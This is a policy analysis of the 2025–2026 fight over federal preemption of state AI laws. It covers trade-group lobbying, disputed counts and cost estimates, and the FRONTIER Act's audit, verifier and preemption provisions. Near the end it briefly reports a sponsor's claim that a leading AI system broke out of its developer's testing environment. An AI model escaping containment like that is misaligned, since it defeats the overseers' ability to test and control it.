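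On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were still looking for another place for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of state AI laws it considered objectionable (Economic Policy Institute, *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*). States with such laws could also lose some federal funding. The order exempted state laws on children and on governments' own use of AI, according to *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues at the law firm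 Fenwick, 2025).

A president cannot void state laws by executive order. *President Trump Unveils AI EO Advancing Federal Preemption of State Laws*, a summary by another law firm, Akin, concludes that the plan ultimately needs Congress to act.

CTA, BSA and the US Chamber all responded that day, CTA most enthusiastically. Shapiro praised the order for "elevating the federal government as the only body equipped to set nationwide guardrails" (Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025)). The US Chamber commended Trump but said Congress had to make the policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025)).

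The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomed one part of the executive order, an instruction to the White House to draft legislation. *BSA Welcomes AI Executive Order's Call to Advance Federal Legislation* (2025) calls for a law "grounded in areas of consensus" and for work with both parties, but does not mention suing states or withholding money. As in June, BSA supported a national policy without endorsing the most aggressive way of getting one.

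### The coalition letter of January 28, 2026

In January 2026, CTA finally joined other technology groups in a letter to Congress on preemption. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, led the letter, which CTA, CCIA and NetChoice signed along with 39 other organizations. Most of these were free-market or conservative groups, such as Americans for Tax Reform and the Goldwater Institute. Adam Thierer of R Street also signed. His 2024 proposal for a "learning period moratorium" seems to have been the origin of the campaign.

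Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for a "targeted" law that "temporarily preempts certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence". Compared with the 2025 request:

| | 2025 moratorium | January 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ten years | "Limited period", no number given |
| State laws affected | Nearly all AI-specific laws | "Certain" AI-specific laws, not named |
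| General laws | Stay in force | "Existing laws" continue to apply |
| Federal rules | None required | None required at the outset; Congress would work on them during the pause |

The new request sounds much narrower, but the signers did not specify how long the pause would last or what it would exempt. A five-year pause with a few exemptions would fit the letter, and a ten-year one might too, since the moratorium's supporters had also called that a "temporary pause". The signers did at least accept that preemption without federal rules should end at some point, and they said they did not want to lock in a permanent outcome before people understood the technology.

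BSA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber did not sign. There is some evidence that BSA's position differed, because it issued its own guidance asking for "preemption with precision" (MLex, *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*). The US Chamber had asked in December for a permanent national policy and might have found a temporary one inadequate, but it could equally have had another reason for not signing.

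### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20 the White House published the framework that the executive order had called for, asking Congress to override state laws on AI development but leave general laws alone. CTA welcomed it the same day, again saying that the patchwork of state laws hurt startups. CTA now wanted a standard "passed by Congress and signed into law by the President", whereas in December Shapiro had praised a policy made by the president alone.

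The Consumer Technology Association's *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026) also endorses special protection for children and regulation of harmful deepfakes. States passed 67 laws on deepfakes in 2025, nearly half of the 144 AI laws counted in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Many of the laws behind CTA's usual statistics on the "chaotic maze" therefore address a problem that CTA itself wants regulated.

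In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) criticized the White House's reasoning but accepted that federal preemption can be useful. Hayden preferred a bill by Blackburn that would set a federal floor of protections for children and consumers and let states pass stronger ones. CTA's "one rulebook" would not allow that.

### How big is the patchwork?

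CCIA counted 1,134 state "bills to regulate AI" introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its NCSL data was last updated on July 10, so the 131 do not include the two laws that matter most for frontier developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which governors signed later that year.

The larger problem is that NCSL also tracks bills on government use, studies and appropriations, so 1,134 is far too high as an estimate of how many bills affect business. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) sorts 1,033 bills from NCSL's list and puts only 10.5% under private-sector use. That share is too low as an estimate, because bills in some other categories, such as health and housing, can also bind companies.

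Other organizations have made their own counts. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) covers bills up to November 21. Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, uses a Vanderbilt University database. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* includes only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI.

| Count for 2025 | Introduced or active | Enacted | Share enacted |
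|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature | about 9% |

MultiState's year-end review found that 28 of the 144 new laws put mandates on private companies, usually in one industry or for one use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* that about 40 proposed bills a year matter to frontier AI development, and that most of them will never become law.

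Companies still pay lobbyists and lawyers to track bills that fail, and the number of bills is not falling. By March 20, 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 AI bills that year, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). A company could reasonably worry about future laws even if few current ones affect it, but CTA usually presents the patchwork as something that already exists.

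It is also doubtful that obeying one state's AI law would mean breaking another's. A reporter for Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of such conflicts. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no case of incompatible duties. Companies still have to check each definition to find out whether the law applies to them.

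In practice, companies often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards said so, and the January letter complained that a few states could set national standards. This objection is serious, since Texans don't vote for California's legislature, but it differs from the complaint that companies must follow 50 sets of rules at once. The trade groups tend to use the two interchangeably.

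### Do small companies suffer most?

CTA's claim that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most is plausible, because legal fees take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Haykel, writing for an organization that opposed the moratorium, agreed that preemption could spare small companies high compliance costs.

The evidence is much weaker than the theory. Crenshaw and Richards reported that 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state laws, but this doesn't measure the costs themselves. They also said new California rules would cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as AI rules.

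Their largest figure came from applying the effects of Colorado's AI law to the whole country. The law had not yet taken effect, so they relied on another group's projection that it would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1%. They said a national decline of that size could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. NetChoice cited this figure in *Congress*, an appeal from November 2025, as the damage from a "fragmented regulatory landscape".

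But the calculation assumes that every state has the same requirements, so it doesn't measure the effect of fragmentation. If the calculation is right, a single federal law as strict as Colorado's would do the same harm. It is an argument against strict rules, whether Congress or the states write them. Supporting CTA's claim would require comparing what small firms pay to follow several different laws with what they would pay under a single law of similar strictness.

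Large companies also stood to gain from the moratorium, though CTA told Johnson that it was "precisely the opposite" of a concession to Big Tech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that it was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and companies largely left the lobbying to trade associations. The moratorium would also have blocked laws like SB 53, which puts its main duties on the largest developers. A moratorium limited to laws that reach small firms would have matched CTA's argument better.

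### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government $39 billion on contracts and bring in $561 billion in extra tax revenue between 2026 and 2035.

For the first, CCIA's economist Trevor Wagener started with the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on consultants, accountants and other professional services over ten years. Wagener took a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, assumed that preemption would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two to get 3%, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

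Wagener gives no source for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if 20 more of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 already use it, a 20% increase would add only eight, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

The tax estimate has a much bigger flaw. It starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect about $114 billion more in 2035 and $561 billion more over the decade. But Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, and CCIA's table labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption". The calculation attributes the entire gain to preemption, which in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if states could regulate it.

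CCIA's own argument doesn't support this. CCIA argues that state laws would slow adoption and delay most of the benefits, not eliminate them. If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's effect, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic impact, but a low forecast doesn't show how much of that impact depends on preemption.

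Six months earlier, during the debate over the moratorium, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) for CCIA had put the total at up to $269 billion. That consisted of $65 billion in contract savings, more than in the November version, and $204 billion in tax revenue. The total more than doubled by November because Wagener switched from assuming that AI contributes a flat $120 billion a year to GDP to using a forecast in which the contribution grows every year. Neither version measures how much state laws have slowed AI adoption.

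## The Obernolte–Trahan bill, June to December 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI law. Unlike the moratorium, it would put federal duties on frontier developers at the same time as it blocked state ones. Its effect on state law changed a great deal over the next six months:

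| Version | Effect on state laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of June 4 | Blocks laws on developing AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Blocks rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | No limit |
| Trahan's outline, November 19 | Leaves stricter state laws in force | Full text not yet published |

### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was 269 pages long and also covered cybersecurity, education, research and the workforce. For frontier developers, it proposed incident reports, mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*). In exchange, states could not regulate model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes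 Federal* describes the clause as restricting state laws that specifically regulate model development.

CTA responded the same day with *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), in which Kinsey Fabrizio welcomed the two sponsors' work, repeated that a key goal was to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and said the draft "helps advance the conversation". Fabrizio did not mention any of the draft's terms or ask Congress to pass it. This caution is understandable, because the draft offered the limited-period preemption requested in the coalition letter CTA had signed in January, but also included mandatory audits, which CTA had objected to in New York.

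By June 14, the draft had drawn opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Opposition to preemption began before the draft came out. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) sent a letter against it, signed by Demand Progress, the American Federation of Teachers, and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On June 17 a coalition including Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center urged Trahan to reconsider, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over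 federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's rules on frontier models and drops most of its other provisions, including the whistleblower protections.

The bill is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines using the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The harm counts only if the model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

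A company's duties depend on its size, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above theirs in this table. The financial thresholds are based on the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
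| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from models used internally, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

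The auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

The bill's test for "good enough" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is very loose because the bill has no method for comparing the two. A developer that expects its model to speed up drug discovery could use that to justify a substantial risk. Commerce Department regulations might supply a method. Until they do, the trade groups' old complaint that there are no standards to audit against applies to the verifiers, but much less to the annual audit.

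The bill would also restore annual audits and the publication of risk assessment results, both of which California had removed from SB 53 after CTA and others objected. California settled for summaries of the results. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from both the audits and the results. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The largest developers would therefore get a single national standard, but it would be stricter than the one they face in California.

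ARI complained that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release dangerous models, which is mostly right. A verifier could recommend changes but not stop a release, although Commerce could write rules that make some corrections mandatory. But if a catastrophic risk were "imminent", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

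This emergency power also has some appeal for developers, because they could demand a hearing and go to court, and because it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the same grounds. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the June draft, had criticized the government for improvising a heavy-handed response against one company without due process. Trahan made a similar argument in September, calling existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

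### What states could no longer do

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies.

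Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at. The Illinois law was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

The July preemption covers fewer subjects than June's, as Trahan's office says, but it is permanent, whereas the June clause would have expired after three years. A state that wanted to regulate chatbots for children would prefer the July version, but one that wanted to audit frontier developers might well have preferred June's, which would have allowed audits once it expired.

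The clause also fits its purpose badly in several places:

- **It misses the strictest kind of state law.** California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against disasters. That duty is not a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report, so on its face Section 9(b) would let a state enact it. The bill would block SB 53, which many developers could live with, and leave room for the part of SB 1047 that they most disliked.
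- **It may reach too far on incident reports.** This part covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without saying that they must be catastrophic. A developer could argue that it blocks a state law on reporting errors by a medical chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this worry about laws protecting patients and consumers.
- **The word "new" is unclear.** It could mean duties that states create after the federal law passes, or any duties beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intend to reach existing laws, but a court would start with the text.

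The preemption clause also has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have another year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with capacity to take them on. The states' own rules could easily be void for 18 months before the first verifier started work, and ARI thought it would take years.

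Congress could fix this quite simply, by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty starts.

### Who supported the July bill

On July 28 Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which quotes praise from people at nine organizations: the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, the Alliance for a Better Future, Secure AI Now, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Encode, the Carnegie Endowment, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Canary Institute for AI Policy.

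Encode is the clearest example of a safety advocate among them. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. Secure AI Now, a different group from the Secure AI Project that sponsored SB 53, called it the strongest federal frontier bill to date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, though it had flaws.

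Most of the nine liked the combination of disclosure and outside checking. Fathom argued that a law with fixed technical rules would soon be out of date, and that competing verifiers could adapt faster. The Foundation for American Innovation made the related point in its analysis that specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. AVERI shared one of ARI's objections and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

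None of the seven trade groups was among the nine quoted. Their absence is weak evidence of what they thought of the bill, since a sponsor chooses whom to quote.

The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. According to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, the group changed its mind after the July rewrite and called the bill the "best proposal (so far)". The rewrite left states free to act on privacy, consumer protection and children, which are a consumer group's main concerns. ARI, a safety group, remained opposed because the bill would permanently stop states from acting on the risks it cares about.

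The division between the two camps is surprising for a bill with tough duties for frontier developers. Consumer groups lose little from preemption limited to catastrophic risk, while safety advocates have to decide whether the federal duties are worth more than the state laws they would lose. Encode and ARI weighed that tradeoff differently.

### The November outline and a stricter state audit

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not advanced further by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the change and noted that the next House would have a Democratic majority.

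This reverses a main selling point of the July bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Jay Obernolte's office had promised a "uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. It is "large" but not "very large", so federal law requires one compliance audit a year. A state then passes a law requiring an audit every six months.

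The July clause voids the state's law because that law imposes a new duty on a developer to have an outsider check how it manages catastrophic risk, one of the three areas closed to states. The developer hires an auditor once a year, wherever it operates.

Under the November outline, the state's law should survive, because more frequent audits protect the public more. If the auditor meets both sets of rules, one of the state audits can also serve as the federal one, so the developer needs two audits a year rather than three. The floor therefore adds one audit a year for this developer. If another state required an audit only every two years, the federal audit would already cover it.

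Developers' costs rise when states impose different requirements rather than repeat the same ones. State representative Doug Fiefia told a panel on December 1 that Utah lawmakers are considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The state could appoint the auditor instead. If two states did that and neither accepted the other's choice, a developer would need two auditors to do much the same work.

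It may also be hard to tell which law is "more protective". For example, a state could require developers to publish audit reports in full. The public would learn more, but so might someone looking for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Congress would have to say who decides which law is more protective, or leave that decision to the courts.

### CCIA's response

Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said on the same panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not really the aim, Keith reported, and that having a harmonized national approach was what mattered. This sounds more flexible than CTA's demand for a standard that states cannot exceed, and CCIA might conceivably accept a floor that states rarely went beyond. But Schruers also wanted a standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, and CCIA was still fighting state laws one by one. In May it had asked Connecticut's governor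 to veto a broad AI bill, SB 5, which the governor signed.

Schruers's best example of conflicting laws was about online safety. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. This is a real problem, and a more concrete conflict than the moratorium's supporters had offered in 2025. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve it, because the July clause expressly leaves states free to regulate age verification.

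Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. That argument has little to do with this bill either, because the state laws it targets mainly concern companies that can afford to train frontier models. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies". The change from the July clause to the November one would make no difference to most of CTA's small members.

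Schruers said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The annual audit is already defined as a comparison of the developer's conduct with its published framework, but the suggestion is a good one for the verifiers.

### Can a floor give companies one rulebook?

Not with any certainty, because any state could add to it. How much this matters depends on how high the floor is.

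The July bill's duties are about as strict as the state laws on many points. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches New York's and is much shorter than California's. It would require ownership disclosures like New York's, but every year instead of every two, and annual audits, as Illinois does. If these duties were a federal floor, a developer that met them would have done most of what the three states require. It might still have to send similar paperwork to several offices, though states could accept the federal filings, as California's law already allows for incident reports.

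Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center recommended roughly this approach at the December panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. States would then have less reason to pass their own laws.

States could still set rules stricter than a federal floor, and companies might then apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, as they often do now. That would give companies a single set of rules, but a state legislature would have written part of it. The trade groups object to this as much as to the paperwork, and no federal floor can resolve that objection.

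The July ceiling wouldn't quite give them a single set of rules either, since states could still impose duties of care and protect whistleblowers. But it would settle the three subjects that frontier laws have concentrated on so far. A developer that cares mostly about audits and reporting would reasonably prefer it.

### Can a ceiling keep pace with AI?

Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft. The July bill's preemption clause has no time limit, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

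The sponsors tried to keep the federal rules current. The bill would require Commerce to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and could lose their licenses if those methods became obsolete. These provisions are a good answer to the worry that Congress would make today's safety tests permanent.

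Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires it to take gains in training efficiency into account. If a better training method let a company build an equally dangerous model with half of 10^26 operations, the company would have no federal duties until Congress amended the law.

A state might try to fill the gap with its own disclosure rule. Under the July clause, the company could sue on the grounds that Section 9 refers to "an AI model" and not only to frontier models. The state could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the clause doesn't apply. It is hard to say who would win. If the bill set only a floor, the state would have a much stronger case.

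The sponsors rewrote their draft in seven weeks. The July bill, H.R. 9925, covers models that escape their developers' control, an issue that was in the news that week. Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. But California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier bills by the time H.R. 9925 reached a House committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

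A ceiling would be easier to defend if Commerce could lower the threshold as well as raise it, and if preemption expired unless Congress renewed it. The June draft had an expiry date. The sponsors dropped it when they narrowed the clause, although they could have kept it.
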